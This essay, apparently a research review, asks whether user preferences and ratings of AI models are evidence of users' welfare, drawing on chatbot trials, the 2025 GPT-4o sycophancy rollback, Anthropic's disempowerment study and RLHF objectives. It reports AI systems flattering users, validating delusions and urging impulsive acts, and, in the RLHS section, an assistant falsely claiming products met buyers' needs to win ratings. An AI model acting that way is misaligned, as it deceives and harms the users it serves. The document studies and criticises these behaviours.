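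In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them one or the other for a five-minute chat. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a stranger, though familiarity could explain the difference.

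However, the numbers in each group show that most of the movement was towards humans. Before the chat, 68% of the people who went on to talk to the AI had chosen an AI, so their preferences hardly changed. Among those who went on to talk to a stranger, the figure had been 62%, and it fell by about 17 points. (The two questions differed slightly, since the earlier one was about a particular experience and the later one about future experiences.)

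On average, these people found the stranger much less judgmental than they had expected, and fear of judgment was one of the main predictors of choosing the AI. Some of the original preferences for AI therefore seem to have rested on a false belief about people, which is one of the ways Hausman's conditions can fail. The strangers had been told to be supportive, so the belief may be less mistaken about strangers in general.

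### Effects on well-being

Before and after the month, Kirk and colleagues gave participants standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social contact. They combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. The relationship-seeking versions had no discernible effect on either. The difference between people with warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10).

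The result for emotional health is fairly informative because the interval is narrow. In the large 2020 experiment, leaving Facebook produced a small improvement in people's emotional state, 0.06 standard deviations. If warmth had changed emotional health by even that much on average, Kirk and colleagues would probably have seen a sign of it, although the comparison is rough because the questionnaires differ.

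People who talked to the warm versions became more attached to the model than people who talked to the cold ones, but both groups ended the month in the same emotional health, so the trial found neither benefit nor harm from the warmth. If the attachment did harm people, the questionnaires missed it or it takes longer than a month to appear. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people may have missed out on what they would otherwise have done with their time.

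The comparison between warm and cold models also can't show whether talking to an AI every day is good for people, because both groups did so. To test that, the researchers had to compare the month-long study with the single-session study. People who discussed politics with the model for a month ended up in somewhat better emotional health than people who had a single session, while those who discussed emotional matters did not. The political conversations may have helped, but people weren't randomly assigned between the two studies, so the difference could also come from who joined each one.

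The difference between topics within the month-long study is more reliable because the researchers assigned topics at random. Participants who discussed their emotions scored 0.06 standard deviations worse on emotional health than those who discussed policy. This is surprising because people initially found emotional conversations more likeable and engaging. The participants who discussed their emotions did about as well as people who had only one session, so the result doesn't mean that the conversations harmed anyone.

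The warm versions temporarily improved people's mood. Participants who discussed emotional matters rated their mood immediately before and after each conversation, and those with relationship-seeking versions ended up about 2.5 points more positive than those with relationship-avoiding ones. This advantage shrank over the month. A hedonist should still count those good moments, just as Kahneman would count the minutes of pain in a colonoscopy, but they were brief and did not show up in the questionnaires.

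A three-week trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* had a similar result for flattery. The researchers assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI system, or to no AI. Those with an AI had twelve conversations about personal dilemmas, many of which involved doing something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. People felt better and more understood after talking to the sycophantic system. But by the end, the three systems did not differ in their effect on affective well-being, which is roughly how good or bad people feel.

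The sycophantic system did seem to make people less satisfied with their real social interactions. Its users rated that satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral system, although they spent as much time with other people. They also felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives. The researchers suggest that effortless understanding from an AI makes friends and family look worse by comparison. The drop in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had preregistered the measure only as exploratory. If the drop is real, though, it is a harm that nobody would detect from the users' consistently good ratings of the AI.

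### Advice that people follow

Acting on an answer expresses a stronger preference for it than giving it five stars. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, tested whether acting on an AI's advice leaves people better off. They had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most participants discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked participants what they had done and how they were doing.

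Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, since GPT-4o offers suggestions even in a chat about hobbies. Among participants with the most severe problems, the figure was 62%, which suggests that they trusted the advice on serious matters too. These figures are self-reported, and some participants may have said they followed the advice because they thought the researchers hoped they would.

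Luettgau and colleagues combined ten measures of mood, health and satisfaction into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than people who had discussed hobbies, perhaps because they had spent 20 minutes thinking about the problem. By the follow-up, this difference had disappeared, and the advice had produced no lasting gain over talking about hobbies.

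In both the treatment and control groups, people who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't. Suppose Tessa follows GPT-4o's suggestion to talk to her manager about her workload, Umar follows its suggestion to try a new trail, and both feel better three weeks later. The advice may have helped them, or people who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. The researchers can't tell these explanations apart because they couldn't randomly assign people to follow advice.

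The trial also had no comparison group that went without a conversation. If chatting about hobbies helped people, advice about personal problems may have helped them equally, and the trial would have found no difference between the two. The result is therefore evidence that such advice is no better for people than a pleasant chat, but it provides little evidence about whether either is better than no conversation.

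The researchers personalised the advice for some participants by giving GPT-4o their personal details and their answers to questions about the problem. These participants were slightly more likely to follow the advice than those who received unpersonalised advice (77.7% compared with 73.6%), and their well-being at the follow-up was slightly higher (by 0.05 on the combined score, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.08). Their well-being was still no higher than that of the people who had talked about hobbies.

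Other trials suggest that personalisation has little effect. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, giving the model a memory of past conversations changed neither how much people liked it nor their emotional and social health. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, 992 people discussed relationship advice with a model on five consecutive days. One version knew nothing about the user, another remembered their earlier conversations, and a third had a summary of their answers to a long questionnaire. Whichever version they used, people felt closer to the model and found it more useful as the days went by, and personalisation didn't increase either effect.

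In the first session, the people with personalised versions were less inclined to take the advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model that seems to know things about a new user may come across as intrusive. But users of the version with memory were also less inclined to take its advice, even though it had no stored information about them on the first day, so the cause may be the instructions the researchers gave both personalised versions. Neither kind of personalisation changed people's confidence in their own abilities, the outcome closest to well-being in this study.

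This result may differ from Luettgau and colleagues' because the studies used different kinds of information about participants. Luettgau and colleagues asked participants about the problem they were about to discuss, which a good adviser would want to know about. A summary of someone's hobbies and personality may be of little use when they want advice on apologising to a sister.

### Which question to ask

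In two randomised comparisons by Kirk and colleagues, helpfulness ratings tracked well-being better than engagingness ratings did. People found the warm versions of the AI more engaging but no more helpful, and their emotional health, measured by questionnaire, was no better. People found emotional conversations more engaging than political ones at first, but over the month they rated them 4.3 points less helpful, and the people who had them reported slightly worse emotional health.

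It would be premature to treat ratings of helpfulness as evidence of well-being. In the three-week trial of sycophantic AI, people rated the sycophantic conversations as more helpful than the neutral ones, though they were no better off by the researchers' measures. Someone who has just been told they did nothing wrong may well feel helped.

More specific questions may give better evidence of well-being. In a shorter experiment by the same researchers, 391 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or neutral system and then rated different kinds of support. The sycophantic system scored higher for understanding and care, for recognising the user's strengths, and for making the user feel certain about what to do, but the two systems didn't differ significantly on practical advice or new perspectives. Similarly, people who picked a sycophantic system after trying three were no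 more likely than the others to say their pick gave the most useful advice. When asked about the advice itself, people seem able to tell that flattery doesn't make it better.

People seem to have trouble recognizing flattery from AI systems. According to HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026), a news report on the *Science* paper by Cheng and colleagues, participants described sycophantic and non-sycophantic systems as objective at the same rate. In an earlier version of that paper, participants also trusted the sycophantic system more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. Asking users whether an assistant is trustworthy or unbiased would therefore not have revealed the sycophancy.

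How bad flattery looks also depends on what researchers compare it with. In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, the alternative was a system with instructions to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Few people would want such an adviser, and part of the gap in ratings and in willingness to make amends may come from the disapproval rather than the flattery. The three-week trial used a neutral system instead. In an additional experiment by the same researchers, with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic system did not make people blame the other person more or consider their perspective less than a conversation with a neutral system did. So we have good evidence that flattery leaves people surer of themselves than criticism does, but less evidence that it distorts their judgment compared with an even-handed answer.

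When a question is asked may matter as much as how it is worded. Luettgau and colleagues asked people weeks later whether the advice they followed had made them feel better. Both their answers and their well-being scores were about the same for personal advice and hobby advice. We would expect this match if the rating tracked welfare, but people reported both in the same session, so a good mood that day may have raised both.

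### Comparing the trials

The trials differ in how much they can show about welfare, and some weren't designed to measure it. The table's last column gives each trial's outcome closest to well-being.

| Trial | Participants | Length | AI system | Closest measure of well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults | 4 weeks | Llama 3.1, warm to cold | Emotional and social health |
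| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 UK adults | One session, follow-up after 2–3 weeks | GPT-4o | Combined score from ten measures |
| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | 1,364 US adults | 3 weeks | GPT-4o, sycophantic to challenging | Affective well-being, satisfaction with social life |
| Cheng and colleagues, live experiment | 800 adults | One session | GPT-4o, approving or disapproving | Willingness to repair a relationship |
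| Shi and colleagues, month-long study | 981 adults | 4 weeks | ChatGPT | None; preferences only |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 adults | 5 days | A model with or without personalisation | Confidence in one's own abilities |

A trial that finds no effect on well-being is informative only if it was large enough to detect one. The three-week trial split its participants into four groups of about 340. Groups of that size give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.21 standard deviations between two groups, or a somewhat smaller one if they adjust for starting scores. They could easily miss an effect as small as that of leaving Facebook. Kirk and colleagues' null result deserves more weight because they compared two groups of about 800, and repeated use gave any effect more time to build up.

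General questionnaires on depression or loneliness can also miss the benefits of advice. Someone who settles a dispute with their landlord with an assistant's help is better off by almost any theory of welfare, but their anxiety score may not change. Luettgau and colleagues assessed well-being more broadly, using ten measures, so they are less likely to have missed a large benefit. A small benefit confined to one part of people's lives could still have gone undetected in the combined score.

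Participants in these trials were mostly members of the general public who were paid to talk to an AI at set times, often about set topics. Few were probably as lonely or distressed as the people researchers worry about most, who might benefit more from an AI companion or be harmed more by one. Luettgau and colleagues checked for harm that an average could hide. About 6–8% of participants got noticeably worse on short scales of depression or anxiety, but the rates were very similar whether people had discussed their problems or their hobbies.

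The models were also older than those people use now. Llama 3.1 and both versions of GPT-4o came out in 2024, and newer models may give better advice or be harder to stop using.

Other researchers have found benefits. Luettgau and colleagues mention studies in which talking with an AI briefly made people feel better, as it did in Kirk and colleagues' trial. They also mention a large literature on AI products for mental health, though the long-term effectiveness of these products is still disputed. A product that clinicians designed to treat depression may help people even if a friendlier general-purpose model doesn't. The trials in the table are evidence only about friendlier general-purpose models.

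### Average effects and individual choices

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people liked the warm versions of the AI more but were no better off with them. People's preferences about AI could still be evidence of their welfare, because the trial measured average effects, and the average could be zero even if each person's preference were an excellent guide to what benefits them.

Suppose half of all users would choose a warm assistant and half a cold one, and that each user's well-being is 0.1 standard deviations higher with the assistant they would choose. If researchers assign the assistants at random, each one suits half of its users, so average well-being is the same in both groups. The researchers would find no effect of warmth, even though every user would have chosen the assistant that was better for them. Giving everyone the same assistant would not raise average well-being, but letting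 users choose would.

To test this, researchers would have to ask people what they want before assigning it, as Shi and colleagues did in their five-minute experiments. People who had chosen the AI and got it rated the conversation as more empathetic, enjoyable and satisfying than people who had chosen a human and got the AI. But when another AI model scored the AI's messages for empathy, the scores did not differ between the two groups. Among people who talked to a stranger, getting the partner they had chosen made no significant difference.

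One possible explanation is that people who choose an AI know its kind of support suits them, and so they really do get more from the same messages. Another is that people judge a conversation more kindly because they asked for it, so their ratings partly repeat their original choice. If the second explanation is right, a developer who counts both a user's choice of assistant and their high rating in the assistant's favour is counting some of the same evidence twice.

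Researchers can't tell which reading is right from ratings made in the same five minutes, but they could with a longer trial. They could ask people which assistant they want, assign one at random, and measure depression, loneliness and satisfaction with life some months later. People's choices would be evidence of their welfare if those who got their choice were doing better than those who didn't, but evidence of little more than what they like if they had only given higher ratings.

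## Evidence from AI systems and platforms in use

Companies can observe unpaid users of AI systems in large enough numbers to find rare harms. If one conversation in 1,300 goes badly wrong, a trial with about 2,300 conversations, like Luettgau and colleagues', would contain about two such cases, too few to noticeably change an average. But without random assignment or a later follow-up, companies cannot easily tell what effect a conversation had.

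### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its assistant ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

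OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It says the thumbs data probably added to the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

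Changing the weights can have this effect even if each signal stays the same. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points above the candid one. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs signal 0.2, the candid answer's combined score is 0.4 points higher. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer's score is 0.2 points higher, and training will favour flattery.

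Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's evaluations on fixed sets of questions. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by how their clicks, preferences and usage compared with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style. The release process included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

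The user test was a poor check on the training because OpenAI had trained the model partly to get thumbs up, then counted thumbs up to judge whether it had improved. If users give more thumbs up to flattering answers, flattery will raise the score in both training and testing. The testers' impressions were vague and came from few people, but they were more independent because the testers were comparing the model's behaviour with OpenAI's written standards and weren't looking for comfort.

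Users helped expose the problem once everyone had the update. OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback for two days before deciding that the model was not behaving as intended, and it thanked the people who had spoken up. Written complaints can describe a fault that is not visible in the totals of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when users' reactions look good. It also planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people tire of, but flattery may keep some of its appeal, as warmth did in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

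The case is good evidence that users can approve of a model that has a fault its developer considers serious. It is weaker evidence about the thumbs data in particular, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no figures that separate their effects. The company also didn't measure whether anyone was worse off. Some users probably were, if they acted on impulse because the model encouraged them, but we don't know how many.

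### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week in December 2025. They call a conversation disempowering if it makes a user's beliefs about reality less accurate, or leads them to make value judgments that aren't authentically their own or to act against their values.

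This is closely related to Hausman's conditions, though it isn't a definition of welfare. Someone who leaves a conversation with false beliefs fails the condition about true beliefs. Someone who has replaced their own judgment with the assistant's may also have become a worse judge of their own good, unless the assistant's judgment was better. A disempowering conversation can therefore damage the abilities that would make the user's rating of it good evidence of their welfare.

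Transcripts rarely show what a person's values are or what they did next, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models read the transcripts. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of distortion. For example, failing to correct a mistaken statistic counts as mild potential for reality distortion, while confirming a delusion counts as severe. When the potential was moderate or severe, the model also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

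The researchers took the ratings from a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations on which users had clicked thumbs up or down. The table combines these results with the rates of severe potential in the 1.5 million conversations, which Anthropic gives in its summary of the study.

| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Thumbs-up rate if potential was moderate or severe | Thumbs-up rate if there were signs of actual harm |
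|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. Sharma and colleagues estimate that if an assistant had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would involve severe potential for reality distortion.

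These rates depend on how accurately Claude classifies conversations with Claude. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe cases. Severe cases are also rare, so even a low error rate can distort their count. If Claude wrongly rated one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, about two thirds of the severe cases of reality distortion potential would be mistakes. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

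### What the ratings of these conversations show

A conversation with disempowerment potential may do no harm, so the higher ratings don't establish that people like what harms them. Suppose Vera keeps asking Claude what to do about her boyfriend and finally asks it to write a message ending the relationship. She sends the message unchanged and is relieved. The classifier could reasonably label this as moderate potential for action distortion, since Vera has handed over an important decision, yet her thumbs-up may correctly indicate that the conversation was good for her. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human desire to defer to others, and people often benefit from deferring to someone who knows more.

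We also don't know how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The pattern held in every subject area, so it isn't just that people rate conversations about relationships higher than conversations about code. But within each area, people who want reassurance may give higher ratings than people who want a fact.

Cases with signs of actual harm seem more informative, because their ratings can be compared with what happened later. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote things like "I should have listened to my own intuition". Conversations with signs of this kind of harm got fewer thumbs up than average, so ratings and outcomes seem to agree here.

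However, the agreement partly results from the method. The classifier often identified harmful actions by the user's expressions of regret, and a user who has just written that Claude made them do something stupid is unlikely to click thumbs up. The regret and the rating therefore record the same reaction. For reality distortion, the signs of harm included remarks that satisfied users make, such as "you've opened my eyes", so the high ratings are also unsurprising.

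The contrast between the two groups' ratings is still informative. People who regret sending a message have usually seen its effects, and their low ratings reflect that. People who have come to believe in a conspiracy may have ended relationships or lost money over it, but most of them kept their belief, so they had no reason to rate the conversation poorly. A later rating is better evidence than an early one only if the person has since learned that something went wrong.

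High ratings for such conversations needn't lead to a more disempowering assistant, because developers don't train on user ratings alone. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 artificial conversations designed to invite disempowering answers. They sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used best-of-n sampling with a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing from more answers barely changed the share of disempowering ones, so the test didn't show the reward model favouring such answers, as users appeared to, or steering away from them. However, the AI model that graded answers for disempowerment was inconsistent, which could have hidden a modest effect.

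### Feedback that users volunteer

Both companies relied on ratings from users who chose to give them. Anthropic points out that people are more likely to rate conversations that stand out as very helpful or very bad. Clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down also shares the whole conversation, anonymously, with the company. Someone who has just described an affair or a breakdown might still prefer not to click, which would leave the fewest ratings for the conversations that matter most to people's welfare.

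The mix of people and conversations can also change over time. Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't tell whether the assistant, its users or the raters had changed. Suppose 40 of 100 rated conversations are complaints about broken code and 5 have disempowerment potential. If the model gets better at coding and the complaints fall to 10, the share with disempowerment potential rises from 5% to about 7% (5 of 70), even though those 5 conversations haven't changed.

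Regret is also easy to miss. Suppose 100 people give a thumbs up to a message an assistant drafted for them, and 40 of them later wish they hadn't sent it. If only 5 return to change their rating, the company will count 95 approvals, although only 60 people are still glad they sent the message. Anthropic's researchers could find regret only when the user expressed it in the same conversation, so they think they underestimated how often actual harm occurs.

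### Engagement and stated preferences on Twitter

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking people about everything they saw. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. Twitter ranked tweets by predicting how users would engage with them, such as whether they would reply or linger for two minutes. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets in each participant's ranked feed, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. They mixed the tweets together and, for each one, asked the participant whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

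Twitter's own experiments found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed than with a chronological one. By that measure, people preferred the ranked feed. But users surveyed by Milli and colleagues valued its tweets only slightly more (by 0.06 standard deviations) and valued its political tweets less (by 0.18). The ranked feed showed them angrier tweets and more hostility between political camps. It made them angrier, but also a little happier.

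The researchers compared tweets that an algorithm had chosen for engagement with what participants said about them. They didn't record what participants clicked on, so they can't show that the same person lingered on a tweet and then said they didn't want it. Even so, the result is fairly strong evidence against treating time spent on a site as a sign that people want the political content they get there.

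People may not be better off with what they say they want. When the researchers re-ranked each person's tweets by that person's answers, the feed became less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Someone who reads only this feed may be calmer but have a less accurate picture of their opponents. However, the researchers re-ranked only about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement, so a feed built from a larger pool might include more civil tweets from the other side.

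This study is more realistic than a survey about imaginary posts because it used real users' feeds, but it recorded only how people felt after single tweets at one point in time. The experiments that paid people to leave Facebook and Instagram came closer to tracking welfare over time because they measured well-being weeks later.

Later work suggests that some kinds of engagement are better evidence of what people care about than others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. An AI model labelled the values that posts expressed, such as caring or tradition, and the researchers compared these with each user's ranking of the same values. On a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical), the match with users' rankings was 0.30 for posts from accounts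 they followed and −0.15 for the values that X's algorithm tended to promote.

The posts people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well (0.22 to 0.41, depending on the action and the user's political party). Replies hardly matched at all (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), perhaps because people often reply to posts they object to. Yet code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A platform that gives replies more weight than likes may show people more of what they object to.

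Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this explanation causally, and their figures for individual engagement come from only 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people. Matching people's values is also different from improving their welfare. A woman who cares about tradition may like every post about it and still gain nothing from seeing more.

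## Training AI systems with preferences as evidence and not as the goal

To find out whether a developer uses preferences as evidence of welfare, we have to look at how the preferences are used in training. The designers of a social media feed may believe that likes are only a sign of what is good for people, but if their algorithm promotes whatever it predicts people will like, their belief doesn't affect what anyone sees.

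One test of whether a preference is being used as evidence or as the goal is whether other information about the person's good can outweigh it. Suppose a doctor asks Wim how he feels on a new drug. If a bad blood test would lead her to stop the drug even though he likes it, she is using his answer as evidence. If she ignores the blood test and prescribes the drug he likes best, pleasing him is her goal, whatever she believes about health.

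A procedure that passes this test isn't necessarily good, since the blood test might be worthless. The overruling also has to be for the person's own sake. An assistant that refuses to help a user poison a neighbour overrules the user's preference, but the refusal isn't evidence of how its developer thinks preferences relate to the user's welfare.

### The standard objective

In RLHF, developers usually train the assistant to maximise its score from the reward model, less a penalty for departing from the starting model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of these methods, give the objective in a form equivalent to this:

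maximise the average of r(x, y) − w × KL(π, π_ref)

Here x is a request, y is the assistant's answer, and r is the reward model's score for that answer. The assistant in training is π, the starting model is π_ref, and w is the penalty's weight. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the assistant has moved from the starting model. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the assistant's own answers, where π(y|x) is the probability that the assistant gives answer y to request x.

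In the example of the user who quarrelled with a friend, the flattering answer scored 2 and the useful one 1. If the starting model gives each answer half the time and training makes the assistant flatter 99% of the time, its average score rises by 0.49 and the divergence rises from 0 to about 0.64. With w at 0.2, the penalty is only 0.13, so the average score minus the penalty still rises.

The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

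π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/w) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the starting model flattered only 10% of the time, the trained assistant would flatter 94% of the time with w at 0.2 and 23% with w at 1.

Developers include the penalty because they don't fully trust the reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that without the penalty, the assistant may exploit the reward model's errors.

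But the penalty contains no information about which highly rated answers are bad for people. With w at 1, it preserved candour in the example only because the starting model was already candid. If the starting model had flattered 90% of the time and raters had preferred the useful answer, the same penalty would have kept the assistant flattering 77% of the time. Kwa and colleagues also argue that the penalty doesn't solve the problem of heavy-tailed errors in the reward.

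The standard objective therefore fails the test when r is only predicted preference. If a developer who accepts the constitutive view and one who accepts the evidential account used the same scores, starting model and penalty, they would be aiming for the same assistant. Direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem because it is derived from the same objective.

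One could object that the formula already treats preferences as evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets it as a kind of Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and exp(r/w) in the role of the likelihood. A strong prior can outweigh the evidence, as it did with Karin's preference for the answer that told her to stop taking her medicine.

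However, the prior in this formula is the probability that the starting model would give an answer, not the probability that the answer is good for the user. The two may be related if the starting model learned from examples by people who thought carefully about users' interests, but the formula doesn't require that. The "likelihood" doesn't depend on how reliable the raters are, either. If they picked the better answer only 40% of the time, their choice should count against an answer, but in the formula a higher score always counts in its favour. Kwa and colleagues note that developers often adjust the penalty's weight during training to keep the divergence near a target. This adjustment doesn't depend on the quality of the raters' judgment.

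Developers can keep the formula and change what r measures. They already do this when they train models on problems with checkable answers, where r measures correctness instead of predicted preference. They could also make r an estimate of how much an answer benefits the user, with ratings as one of several sources of evidence.

### What alignment researchers want AI systems to aim at

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems act in line with human values, disagree about whether satisfying human preferences should be the goal. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that it should be a machine's only objective. The machine should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them.

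Russell treats behaviour as evidence of preferences, but he doesn't treat preferences as evidence of welfare. Suppose a household robot sees Xenia eat a cake although she has been trying to give up sugar. The robot can conclude that she doesn't really prefer cake, so her behaviour passes the overruling test. But if she prefers cake all things considered, Russell's objective gives the robot no further reason to take into account that it is bad for her.

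The robot's uncertainty still makes it more cautious than an assistant that maximises a fixed score. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which Russell co-wrote, argues that a robot should treat a person pressing its off switch as evidence about what the person wants. For example, suppose the robot estimates that a holiday has a 60% chance of being worth 10 units to Xenia and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Booking it without asking is worth 2 units on average. If the robot first gives Xenia a chance to stop the booking, and she does so exactly when the holiday would be bad for her, the average is 6 units.

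Russell recognises that preferences can change and counts this among the open problems for his approach. For a machine that aims to satisfy people's preferences, changing them might be easier than satisfying them as they are.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things an AI system could align with: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests (or well-being), and values. Gabriel finds it unclear why revealed preferences should have any authority over what AI systems do, since people want things that harm them, and people who have had few opportunities may have learned to want little. Information and good reasoning would correct many mistakes, but an informed person could still want something self-destructive.

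Aiming at interests avoids some of these problems. Gabriel argues that people disagree less about well-being than one might expect, because most accept that it includes things like health, security, education and relationships. This is close to Hausman's appeal to platitudes. But Gabriel doesn't think interests are enough, since stealing might be in someone's interest even if they aren't entitled to do it. He favours principles that can leave people free to direct an AI system within limits, some of which protect their interests.

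Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the basic standard for AI systems and treat the preferences that developers collect as "information" about what people truly care about. They accept that a score based on preferences can work well enough for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people know how to trade cost against comfort. But they argue that a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards.

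This proposal passes the test in that a standard other than preferences can overrule them, but that standard is not the user's welfare. A good assistant, like a good lawyer, may give someone accurate information and respect their decision even when it leaves them worse off.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) make well-being the goal and ask how an AI system may change people's preferences while pursuing it. In their proposal, the system estimates a person's well-being over time from behaviour, feedback and language, and tries to improve it within five limits. It should avoid causing lasting conflict between the person's short-term wants and deeper values, and the person should be able to endorse the result in retrospect. It should not change their preferences too much or too quickly, or make their factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what would be good for them,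 it should keep their options open.

The limits support each other. An AI companion could meet the endorsement condition by making users so attached to it that they approve of everything it has done. Kanwal and Tran's limit on influence is meant to detect this by comparing users' preferences with what they would have been under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, for a tutoring system, a human tutor.

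The proposal is so far only a theoretical sketch and leaves open how to measure most of these quantities. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that someone has to decide which changes in preferences count as improvements. A system could also formally pass the test but fail in practice if it estimated well-being entirely from clicks and ratings, because it would have no other information with which to overrule them.

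### Asking raters a different question

The easiest change is to ask annotators which answer would benefit the user instead of which they prefer. Their comparisons would then at least be testimony about the user's welfare. This takes more work than it seems to, because annotators would need more time and more information about the user.

The trials suggest that "helpful" is too vague, since flattery can earn high ratings for helpfulness too. A developer might instead ask whether the answer gave the user with the quarrel something useful to do next.

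Asking raters a better question produces better evidence, but doesn't by itself provide a way to overrule their answers. If the developer trains a reward model on those answers and maximises its score, raters' opinions about benefit become the goal.

### Feedback after the consequences

Developers can also wait until people know how things turned out before asking what they prefer. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this, called "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation", with a shopping assistant. The assistant could see the price and features of three products, while the buyer had to ask about them. A larger language model played the buyer and compared pairs of conversations, and the researchers used its comparisons to train the assistant.

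In one condition, the simulated buyer judged the conversations before learning anything about the outcome. As training went on, the buyer's satisfaction rose while its purchases got worse. When a buyer needed 8K resolution and none of the three televisions had it, the trained assistant claimed that two of them did. In the other condition, the buyer learned whether the product met its requirement before judging. The assistant trained on these judgments said that none of the televisions had 8K resolution.

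The researchers then had 200 people each shop with one of the two assistants. Participants rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement they had been given. Buyers could then return the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
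| Quality of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The quality score is −1 for a product that doesn't meet the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and 1 for the cheapest product that does meet it. A developer who saw only the first row would have thought the two assistants were about equally good.

People's immediate ratings correlated significantly with the quality of their purchases when they used the assistant trained on hindsight, but not when they used the other one. This makes sense, because liking an honest assistant's advice is some evidence that the advice is good. The value of ratings as evidence therefore depends partly on the assistant people are rating, and training on ratings can make later ratings less informative.

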